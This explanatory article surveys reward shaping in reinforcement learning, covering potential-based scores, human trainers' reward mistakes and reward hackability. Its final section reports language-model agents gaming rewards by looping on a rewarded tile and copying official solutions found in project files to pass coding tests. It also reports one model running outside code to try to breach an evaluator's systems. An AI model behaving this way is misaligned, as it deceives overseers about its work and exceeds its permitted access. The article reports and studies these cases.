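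The horizon matters because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With two actions, there are 16 plans of four steps but only 2 of one step. Laud and DeJong's algorithm starts from one state, tries out the plans whose length equals the horizon, chooses an action, and moves on to the states that this action leads to. It therefore concentrates on a critical region, the states that an agent can reach by following one nearly optimal policy. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) gives the example of a tennis player, who doesn't practise returning a smash while facing backwards. The learning time is polynomial in the size of the critical region and doesn't depend on the total number of states. However, the algorithm requires the horizon to be known in advance.

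Real scores are only approximate. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much such a score can reduce the learning needed if the true value of every state is at most β times its score. The algorithm uses β times the score as a ceiling on its value estimates and uses the score to set the size of its exploration bonuses, instead of adding the discounted change in score to the reward.

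Suppose the agent stands at a junction worth 0.5, and the first cell on the left has a score of 0.2. If β is 1.5, that cell can be worth at most 0.3, so the agent soon stops going left and never has to explore the states it can reach only that way. If β is 3, the cell could be worth up to 0.6, so the agent can't rule out the left side.

Their bound limits the return that the agent misses while learning, and its main term grows with the square root of the number of states the agent can't rule out. If the score lets the agent rule out three quarters of the states, this term halves. In their simulated mazes, shaping helped most when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal on one side. It helped much less in a single corridor, where there was no wrong side to rule out. Scores with a β of 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, but learning got worse when β was very large.

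### Scale and offset

If a score acts as a first guess, it has to suit the estimates that the learner starts with. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how. Let Q₀ be the starting estimate for every action, and let R′ be the base reward plus the shaping reward. The first time the agent tries an action, its estimate rises if

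R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls if R′ is smaller. An agent that usually picks the action with the highest estimate will then repeat the action or avoid it. In the corridor with the ideal score, the starting estimate makes a large difference:

| Starting estimate Q₀ | R′ must exceed | After a step right (R′ = 0) | After a step left (R′ from −0.073 to −0.19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Estimate falls | Estimate falls |
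| −0.1 | −0.01 | Estimate rises | Estimate falls |
| −2 | −0.2 | Estimate rises | Estimate rises |

The agent judges actions correctly at once only in the middle row. In the top row, every action turns out worse than it estimated, and in the bottom row it may keep repeating a bad first choice. Müller and Kudenko saw both problems on a 25 by 25 grid, using the exact value function as the score. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. Those that started at zero learned fast but took much longer to become reliable, because an untried action looked as good as the best one. Starting the estimates slightly below zero solved this problem.

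Designers can't easily choose the starting estimates of a neural network, but they can shift the score. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the score of every state except the final ones raises each shaping reward by b, except on the last step. Müller and Kudenko recommend

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where r is the base reward for an ordinary step. They tested this on a grid where only the goal had a reward, with starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. In each case, only the agents with the matching offset learned the best route within 250,000 steps.

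The offset b also mattered for neural networks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and every step gives a reward of −1. The score was the car's speed. Agents learned the best policies with b = 1, which cancels the penalty for each step, and of the other offsets only b = 0 solved the task reliably. In the cart-and-pole task, where every step gives a reward of 1, shaping sped up learning when b was zero or negative, but agents failed almost completely when b was positive.

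Final states must still score zero when an offset shifts the other scores. On a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and the discount factor was 0.95, the offset that matched starting estimates of zero lowered those scores by 20. Ending an episode could then bring a large shaping reward, even if the agent had only run out of time. In some runs the agent learned quickly, but in others it kept returning to a place where time had run out before.

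The scores must also stay below the goal's reward if the estimates start at zero, because an agent that enters the goal gains that reward but loses the score of the state it came from. The cell numbers in the corridor break this rule. Leaving from cell 4 earns −3 and a step back only −1.3, so an agent there has to add up the rewards over 14 steps before leaving has the higher total. Without shaping, one step would be enough. Dividing the scores by 5 solves the problem. Leaving then earns 0.2, each step towards the exit earns between 0.12 and 0.16, and all other moves earn less than zero.

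No choice of scale or offset gives every reward the right sign if the score is continuous. When scores are positive, the agent loses reward for any improvement smaller than

(1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s)

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a score of 0.8, the agent is penalised for any improvement smaller than about 0.008. When scores are negative, small declines earn a reward instead. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by replacing the score Φ with an exponential function of it, such as 32 to the power of Φ. With a suitable offset, the smallest improvement that earns a reward is about 0.003, whatever the current score.

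### Tests on simulated robots

Small time steps are normal in robotics. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to run, using a controller that acted 100 times a second. A score near 1 would have to rise by about 0.01 in a hundredth of a second for the shaping reward to be positive. They found that the discounted change made learning unstable, so they left the discount factor out of the shaping reward and gave up the exact guarantee.

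The base reward was mainly for running and turning at the commanded speed. The scores expressed three further principles: stay upright, keep the body at a height of 0.6 metres, and keep the legs symmetrical. Jeon and colleagues compared the base reward alone with two forms of shaping, one adding the scores themselves to the reward and the other adding the changes in the scores, in ten runs each. Adding the changes sped up learning only marginally, but it made the results more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, against 1.905 for adding the scores and 2.025 for no shaping.

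The larger benefit was easier tuning. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each score from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance changed far less when they rewarded agents for changes in the scores than for the scores themselves, because agents that received large scores directly as rewards neglected the task. This may save more time than faster training for a designer who would otherwise spend days adjusting weights.

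Rewarding only changes in score can also hinder learning. Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, show this with an agent that has to walk to a flag and then grab it. The flag's position has a score of 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.7. The agent receives a reward of 0.35 when it arrives. If it then stays without grabbing the flag, it loses 0.15 at every step, and the discounted losses add up to 0.35, which cancels the reward for arriving. An agent that hasn't discovered grabbing therefore learns nothing about whether it was right to go to the flag.

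Schubert and colleagues pay the score itself instead and accept a weaker guarantee. The agent will end up in the same set of states as before, but it may take a different route. The guarantee applies to tasks where the agent can stay at the goal and earn 1 at every step. If every other state pays at most Δ, which must be below 1, and the best policy reaches the goal for good by step t₀, a discount factor above

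Δ^(1/(t₀ − 1))

is enough. With Δ at 0.5 and t₀ at 11, that is about 0.93. The corridor doesn't qualify, because leaving it ends the episode.

Schubert and colleagues mainly tested this on a simulated robot that had to push a box across a table. The score rose as the robot got further along a rough plan and kept closer to it. They trained 40 agents with each method. When the extra reward was the score itself, some agents succeeded consistently after about 300 episodes. None did so after 1,500 episodes with the discounted change in score as the extra reward, or without shaping. They had tuned the score separately for each kind of shaping, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. The faster learning is probably worth the weaker guarantee for someone who only cares that the box arrives.

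### Scores that point the wrong way

Even a well-scaled score can send the agent into a dead end. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid tasks, the straight line to the goal often doesn't pass through the gap in the wall or lava. The table shows the average success rate over three million training steps, with ten runs for each figure.

| Score | Lava, 7 by 7 view | Lava, 5 by 5 view | Wall, 7 by 7 view | Wall, 5 by 5 view |
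|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 44% | 89% | 94% |
| Minus the shortest-path distance | 84% | 79% | 88% | 65% |
| Minus the straight-line distance | 45% | 45% | 90% | 82% |

In the lava task, agents without shaping mostly failed because they never found the gap. The shortest-path score leads agents through it and helped a great deal, while the straight-line score made no clear difference. Early deaths can't fully explain this difference, because the shortest-path score also caused many of them with the smaller view. In the wall task, agents already did well without shaping, so there was little to gain. With the smaller view, the straight-line score clearly slowed learning. The shortest-path score's low average comes largely from the three runs that never learned, and with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

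Computing the shortest-path score requires a map of the walls and lava, which the agent never sees, so the teacher has to know more than "nearer the goal is better".

Schubert and colleagues found the same weakness in a score equal to minus the box's distance from its target. This score worked best of all in an easy version of the pushing task, but it failed when the arm had to go round the box first, because the box doesn't get closer to the target during that detour.

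A score can also discourage exploration that the task requires. *RECREG* (2026), a study of learning under safety rules, tests automated potential-based shaping in a gridworld. One learning algorithm became slightly unstable and settled on a worse policy than it could have reached. Another collapsed to the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward.

Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, suggest measuring distance by the number of actions the agent still needs, so that a cell just behind a wall counts as far away. The teacher doesn't have to know this number. An agent first acts at random, and a neural network learns from these runs to predict the discounted reward, which is higher when fewer actions remain. The prediction serves as the score, with a weight that falls as training goes on. The random agent has to reach the goal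 sometimes, or the network has no rewards to learn from.

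## What mistakes do people make when they give rewards?

A common mistake is to judge each state or action by itself, although the agent adds up the rewards. Experts do this when they write reward functions, and untrained people do it when they reward an agent live. The agent may then earn the most reward by collecting rewards along the way and never finishing the task.

### Rating each state by itself

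In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to train an agent for a small task called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of a grid and water is in another. The agent can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty, and each meal relieves its hunger for one step. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of an episode's 200 steps as possible.

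The participants, 17 of whom were doctoral students, had about an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. The obvious choice was 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for the rest. All the available algorithms could learn from those rewards, but 97% of the participants added shaping anyway.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each participant's rewards and checked whether it did the real task as well as possible. 25 of the 30 reward functions passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

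People made mistakes mainly because they ranked the states by how good they seemed, which 83% of the participants described doing. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. This participant gave rewards of 1 for neither, −1 for both, 0.3 for hunger alone and −0.35 for thirst alone.

These ratings look sensible, but they add up badly. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study. The agent has just had a drink, walks to the food, eats five times, becomes thirsty and walks back:

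| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eating | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Whole trip | 23 | | −1.3 |

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking can earn 23 × 0.3 = 6.9 in the same time, or about 3.9 if it is thirsty on a tenth of the steps. It never eats, but it gets the higher return. Booth and colleagues confirmed that the best policy under these rewards is to keep drinking indefinitely. Under the obvious reward, the trip is worth 5 and staying at the water is worth 0.

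Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state.

The same four ratings would have been harmless as state scores if the agent had received the obvious reward plus the discounted change in score. A state score requires a judgement of how good a situation looks, but it is a mistake to give the agent that judgement as a reward at every step.

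### Fitting the reward to one learner

Most designers revise their rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, change the numbers and try again. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function this way. The final numbers may suit the algorithm used for testing but fail with others.

Booth and colleagues tested whether reward functions that work well for one learner also work well for others. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real task. They then changed one setting of the learner and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.11 when the learning rate changed and 0.07 when the discount factor fell from 0.99 to 0.8. A correlation close to 1 would have meant that the functions ranked in nearly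 the same order both times.

The second figure is less surprising than it looks, because the discount factor is part of the return, so changing it can change which policy is best. That doesn't explain the first figure, but many of the 5,196 functions specified the wrong task, since the researchers had removed only the most obvious failures. A fairer test used 107 participant-written functions that were correct for at least the easier layouts. The correlations across pairs of four learning algorithms were between −0.08 and 0.25. With one of these functions, agents spent about 139,000 of a million training steps without hunger under one algorithm and about 15,000 under another.

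Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting in the participants' final choices. They considered 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that passed the easier test. Of these, 15 had rejected a function that did clearly better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose definition of overfitting, since one better result is enough. Still, the finding shows that trial and error often led people away from rewards that would have worked well in other settings.

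Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once to help the chosen algorithm learn it. The designer can then tune the second version freely and still measure success with the first.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found similar problems in published research. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and proposed eight checks:

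| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policies stay the same |
| Order of preference | A drive that people agree is worse gets a higher return |
| Risk | Driving gets a higher return than staying parked even if crashes are far too likely |
| Loopholes | Trained agents keep doing something unwanted that earns reward |
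| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something important, such as passengers' comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same damage, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the task's reward to help the learner |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor or when an episode ends |

Failing one of the first four checks means that the reward function has a fault. Failing one of the others is only a warning.

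Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or keeping away from other vehicles, and penalties for changing lanes. Each is a reasonable rule of thumb that can be wrong in a particular situation. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail, often by writing to the researchers. Eight used shaping, but none of these separated the shaping from the reward for the task itself or discussed whether the shaping changed which policies were best. The review did not measure how often it did. Only one of the eight papers discussed a harmful effect. Its simulated racing cars always steered toward the middle of the track, so they missed the best line.

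The second check, which gave a more definite result, compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Everyone would presumably prefer the parked car, but in seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, the crash had the higher return. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how this can happen. If a car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 for a crash, four good steps and a crash add up to 3, while a parked car earns 0. As in Hungry Thirsty, each reward looks sensible on its own, and the problem appears only when the rewards are added up.

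The other two reward functions ranked the two drives correctly but failed the third check, which tests how much risk a reward function allows. Suppose that arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. These rewards put the outcomes in the right order, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so driving still scores higher than staying parked. Parking scores higher only if the car crashes on more than one trip in six.

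Knox and colleagues converted such break-even points into kilometres per crash and compared them with rough estimates for human drivers. Even under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, driving would be worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. The calculations leave out discounting, although most of the papers used it in training.

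A realistic crash penalty could stop the agent from learning at all, because a beginner that crashes often would score best by staying parked and would never practise. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. In the second case, the small penalty is temporary shaping, and the final objective is still the right one.

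### Why TAMER ignores the future

People can also reward an agent live, by pressing a button while they watch it. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents a method for this called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The paper uses "shaping" in Skinner's sense, so the agent has no base reward and learns only from the trainer.

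A TAMER agent learns to predict what feedback the trainer would give for each action in each state. Whenever the trainer gives feedback, the agent uses it to correct its prediction. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't learn from silence, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may already be satisfied.

Knox and Stone treat feedback as a label on the agent's recent behaviour, because an attentive trainer has already thought about where an action leads before pressing the button. The agent therefore doesn't add up the feedback it expects in future. An ordinary reinforcement learner has to add up expected rewards, because a reward at the end of a task doesn't show which earlier actions were responsible for it.

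Suppose a trainer in the five-cell corridor gives 1 for every step right and 0 for every step left. A TAMER agent learns to predict 1 for "right" and 0 for "left", so it walks out. An ordinary learner that treated the same feedback as its reward would earn more by moving back and forth forever than by leaving, as with the earlier bonus for forward steps.

TAMER doesn't need deliberate exploration in many tasks. If the agent keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer's negative feedback lowers the predicted reward for that action until another looks better. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because an agent that acts several times a second takes its next action before the trainer can respond to the last one. The method therefore has to divide each feedback signal among several recent steps.

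In Knox and Stone's two test tasks, people without technical training taught TAMER agents a good policy in fewer attempts than ordinary learners needed. But a TAMER agent depends on its trainer to recognise good moves. An agent that receives scores for states can discover that an unpromising move leads to a better state, while a TAMER trainer has to know this already and reward the move.

### Rewards as messages

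TAMER assumes that feedback is about what the agent has just done, which is not always true. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people train Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. The trainers could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time and could click on an object to show that the message was about it. The instructions described these messages as feedback.

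Many trainers instead used rewards to guide Sophie's next action. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of her. No correct way of baking the cake ends with an empty bowl on the shelf, so they must have meant something like "pick that up next". The learning algorithm treated every reward as feedback on the present situation and the last action, so it strengthened whatever Sophie had just done. The option to click on objects may have encouraged people to give this kind of guidance, but the study shows that they wanted a way to give it.

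On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive, and most trainers already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that trainers may also have favoured positive rewards because Sophie didn't visibly react to negative ones and so seemed to ignore them. All but one of the trainers still taught Sophie the task.

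In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested directly whether people expect a learner to add up rewards. Participants taught a virtual dog to follow a path to a house on a three-by-three grid, walking up twice and right twice without entering the four garden tiles. After each step, the teacher could respond with anything from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (1), with scolding (−0.5) and praise (0.5) in between.

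Suppose a teacher praises every correct step and every return from the garden to the path, scolds the dog for each step onto a garden tile, and gives treats when it enters the house. The dog could take the direct route, or it could first walk most of the way, go back to the start through the garden and then take the direct route:

| Route | Praise | Scolding | Treats | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
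| Straight to the house | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Once round through the garden, then to the house | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3.5 |

Each response correctly marks a step as right or wrong, but a dog that maximises its return will take the detour. If it has unlimited time and doesn't discount later rewards, it will never go in.

In the first experiment, 39 people responded to single steps by 24 different dogs, and 36 of them created at least one loop of this kind. Of the 39, 35 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing, so they did not simply assume that dogs can't weigh up a series of rewards. A group of 16 teachers rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even in the wrong direction. In effect, they used the state's score itself as the reward, so a dog could gain net reward by walking back and forth along the path.

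People might correct such loops once a dog has learned the task. In a second experiment, a single dog improved over several days whatever the teacher did, then walked round the loop on the last day. In an earlier report of this experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found that 24 of 37 teachers still gave more reward than punishment for the loop. In another version, the dog first performed perfectly for seven days, and the average total for the loop was no longer clearly above zero. Teachers reduced their rewards for the steps along the way but didn't stop giving them.

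The third set of experiments used dogs that really learned. In the first experiment, 180 people each taught one of six learning algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised the return, and two treated each of the teacher's responses as evidence about which actions the teacher wanted. All six learned to stay on the path. The teachers could get the two evidence-based learners to enter the house reliably, but they couldn't teach the complete task to the other four, which exploited the loops. The teachers also didn't reduce their rewards when a dog exploited them.

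The return-maximising learners could be taught. A simulated teacher that rewarded only reaching the house, and punished walking backwards or entering the garden, could train every type. But people don't naturally teach that way. They also seem to think of punishment as a way to communicate. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to be as effective as a harmful one.

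### Learners that read feedback differently

One response is to design the learner around the way people teach. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues did this in *Policy Shaping* (2013) by treating feedback as a label that marks an action as right or wrong. Suppose the trainer's labels are correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is a good one is then

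C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C is 0.8 and the action has three "right" labels and one "wrong" label, Δ is 2 and the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. To choose an action, the agent multiplies these probabilities by those from its own learning. More praise makes the agent more certain that an action is right, but the agent doesn't collect praise as reward, so it has no incentive to repeat a loop. The method still goes wrong if the trainer praises an empty bowl to suggest the next step.

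MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues proposed another reading of feedback in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They treat it as a comment on how much better or worse an action is than what the agent currently does. In reinforcement learning, this difference is called the advantage. It is the return from taking the action and then following the current policy, minus the return from following the current policy throughout.

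In the corridor with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that steps left or right at random has an expected return of about 0.47 from cell 3. A step right raises this to 0.64, so its advantage is 0.17 and it deserves praise. Once the agent always steps right, the same step has an advantage of 0, because the agent would have taken it anyway. A step left now has an advantage of −0.17.

This reading fits the finding that teachers give smaller rewards as a dog improves, but it fits less well with the finding that they kept rewarding a dog that had performed perfectly for days. A learner that took those rewards as exact advantages would reach the impossible conclusion that its usual behaviour was better than usual. The algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues avoids the worst consequences because it uses feedback to make an action more or less likely and doesn't add up future feedback.

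### Checking a written reward against a person's rankings

Written rewards need a different remedy, because the learner will add them up. The driving review's comparison of a crash with a parked car can be extended to many pairs of runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which run in each pair is better, and a program checks which run has the higher return. The coefficient is

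(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y those that are tied only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

For example, a person ranks a successful drive first, a parked car second and a crash third, which gives three pairs to compare. If the reward function puts the crash above the parked car but gets the other two pairs right, the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The designer can see that something is wrong before training an agent.

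In tasks that go on forever, adding the discounted change in a state score to the reward doesn't alter the coefficient, as long as all runs start from the same distribution of states. A designer can therefore add such a hint without making the reward look better or worse by this measure. In a study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task. They picked a function that trained good agents 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient.

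The Lunar Lander practitioners described earlier, who had to set the weights themselves, also did better when they saw this coefficient, and they reported a 30% lower workload. Because tuning the weights by hand was still laborious, Muslimani and colleagues then trained a reward model to maximise an approximate version of the coefficient directly. For each pair, the approximation squeezes the difference between the two returns into the range from −1 to 1. This limits the effect of a pair that the person labelled wrongly, however large the difference. In Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards worked at least as well as those from the usual training method. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they produced more distinct driving styles that matched different preferences.

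A high coefficient shows only that the reward function ranks the compared runs correctly. If no run contains a loop, a reward function can score a perfect 1 and still make looping the best policy. The people choosing the runs therefore have to include some bad behaviour that no agent has shown yet, such as a car that stays parked or a dog that walks in circles.

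## What happens to the wishes a shaping reward leaves out?

An agent has no incentive to satisfy a wish that its reward leaves out, and it may violate that wish to earn more reward. If a teacher uses shaping to add the wish, the shaping has to change the objective, and any errors or gaps in the score then become part of the objective too. Several methods reduce the damage, but most need some information about the missing wishes.

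### The dilemma

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for each parcel and loses 1 for each minute it takes. It can go through a crowded square in 5 minutes, along a cycle lane in 6, or down a quiet side street in 7. The teacher wants it to keep clear of people and uses the earlier score, which is 0 at two metres or more and falls to −1 on contact. The robot starts one metre from a person, so its first state scores −0.5. Assume that receiving the score itself at every step would add up to −4 in the square and 0 on the other routes, and that later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

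| Route | Base reward | With the discounted change in score | With the score itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded square | 5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Cycle lane | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Side street | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |

Rewarding the discounted change in score adds 0.5 to every route, so the robot still drives through the crowd. Rewarding the score itself gets the robot out of the square but sends it into the cycle lane. The teacher would have preferred the side street but forgot to account for cyclists in the score. Under the base reward alone, the robot would have happened to avoid them.

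Policy-invariant shaping can still affect the behaviour of an agent that stops learning early. With little training, the robot might stay out of the square because the scores there are low and it hasn't yet learned that going through the square is faster.

The score can also influence which of several equally good policies the agent learns. In the milk task, 48,620 routes earned the same base reward. A low score near quiet babies would leave these routes tied, but it could affect which one the agent finds first and keeps using. A teacher can't rely on this, because more training or a small change in the rewards could move the agent to another route.

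### Rewarding only some of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a reward covers only part of what a person wants. In its model, the person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so they can't all increase forever. A robot receives a fixed reward that depends on only some of these attributes, and it keeps changing the world to increase that reward until it can increase it no further.

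If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the reward leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could reduce one of them further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that earns reward.

This may be harmless if the lowest level is tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which it isn't. Choose any level of utility, however low. The robot will eventually push the person's utility down to that level or below it if two things are true:

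- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one of the missing attributes can fall far enough.

The first condition typically comes from diminishing returns, since each further gain is worth less while the losses keep mounting. The result doesn't depend on the robot's algorithm or on which attributes the designer chose to include.

For example, let utility be √*a* + √*b*, where *a* and *b* share a budget of 100 and neither can fall below zero. The reward equals *a* alone. At the start, *a* is 4 and *b* is 36, and the robot spends the unused 60 on *a* before it takes anything from *b*.

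| Stage | a (the reward) | b | Unused budget | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 36 | 60 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Budget used up | 64 | 36 | 0 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| Nothing left of b | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

Stopping at the second stage would be almost ideal, because the highest possible utility is about 14.1, reached when each attribute is 50. But the reward rises steadily from 4 to 100, so it doesn't show when to stop. The best stopping point also depends on b. If the robot had started with a at 4 and b at 96, that point would have been 50 instead of 64.

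The order of the robot's steps also matters. A robot that reduced b before using the spare budget would first reach a = 40 and b = 0, where utility is only 6.3. Someone who stopped it there would be worse off than at the start.

The final utility of 10 is still higher than the initial 8, so the outcome in this example is milder than the one in the theorem. Losing all of b lowers the person's utility by only 6. If utility were log a + log b, it would fall without limit as b approached zero.

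Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens when they reward any other pair.

In this model, adding a score for a missing wish protects that wish but not the others, as with the robot in the cycle lane. The model assumes that all the attributes compete for resources, but an agent may be able to satisfy a real wish without using any.

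### Why a simplified reward is rarely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined when a designer can leave details out of a reward without ever rewarding a change for the worse. They call a written reward hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the written return but lowers the true return. The true return is what the policy would earn if the designer's reward included everything that matters.

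Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean:

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Written reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No switch raises one total and lowers the other |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone beats the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Cleaning more rooms is always at least as good |
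| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom beat the kitchen, which is worth more |

The safe cases are no longer safe if the robot can act at random. In the top row, suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and another cleans the attic half the time. The kitchen policy has a true return of 1 and a written return of 0. The attic policy has 0.5 for both, so the worse policy has the higher written return.

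Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a written reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. This is because returns are weighted sums of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, and small changes in these frequencies can always exploit a difference between two sets of weights. The same problem remains if the agent may use only policies that are nearly best under the written reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

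If the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, there is always some useful written reward that differs from the true one and is still unhackable. But a designer would need to know the true reward to check that a particular candidate is safe.

Since policy-invariant shaping doesn't change how policies rank, a reward that was hackable before shaping remains hackable.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is very strict. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy washes no dishes but solves climate change, even though no dishwashing robot would ever find that policy. A hackable reward may cause no trouble in practice. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every policy, but it doesn't show how often agents find the bad ones.

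### Reward hacking in recent models

In experiments, capable language models often engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on the written reward in a way that its author did not want.

The closest case to shaping is Boat Race, a small grid on which an agent should complete laps. The agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, much like a bonus for each step forward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave this task to language models as text and used a hidden score to measure what the designer wanted. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, with a hidden score of 48 and a visible reward of 24.

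Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models on the visible reward. The two largest reached a visible reward of about 22 by going back and forth, but their hidden scores were near 0. The visible reward therefore hardly distinguished completing laps from going back and forth. They also tried encouraging exploration, giving the model a longer memory of its own moves and assigning credit step by step, but none of these solved the problem in the tasks where they tried them.

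The models weren't told the purpose of the race, so they may have partly misunderstood the task. Telling another Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, still less than half of what the best model scored without that instruction.

In programming tasks, the reward usually comes from tests the finished code must pass. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) studies agents that search the project's files for the official solution instead of working out a fix. Developers often build these tasks by copying a whole project and resetting it to an earlier date, which can leave the later fix somewhere in the copy. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reports a June 2026 audit by the coding company Cursor, in which a model judged that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up 63% of its successful solutions on one benchmark.

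Reinforcement learning seems to make reward hacking more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The hacking rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests. The survey warns that this is a single family of models and that the rates depend on the test.

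It is less clear whether more capable models hack more often, and Rogero cites studies with conflicting results. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model tested sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, but there was no clear trend with capability. When AISI accidentally set an impossible task, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

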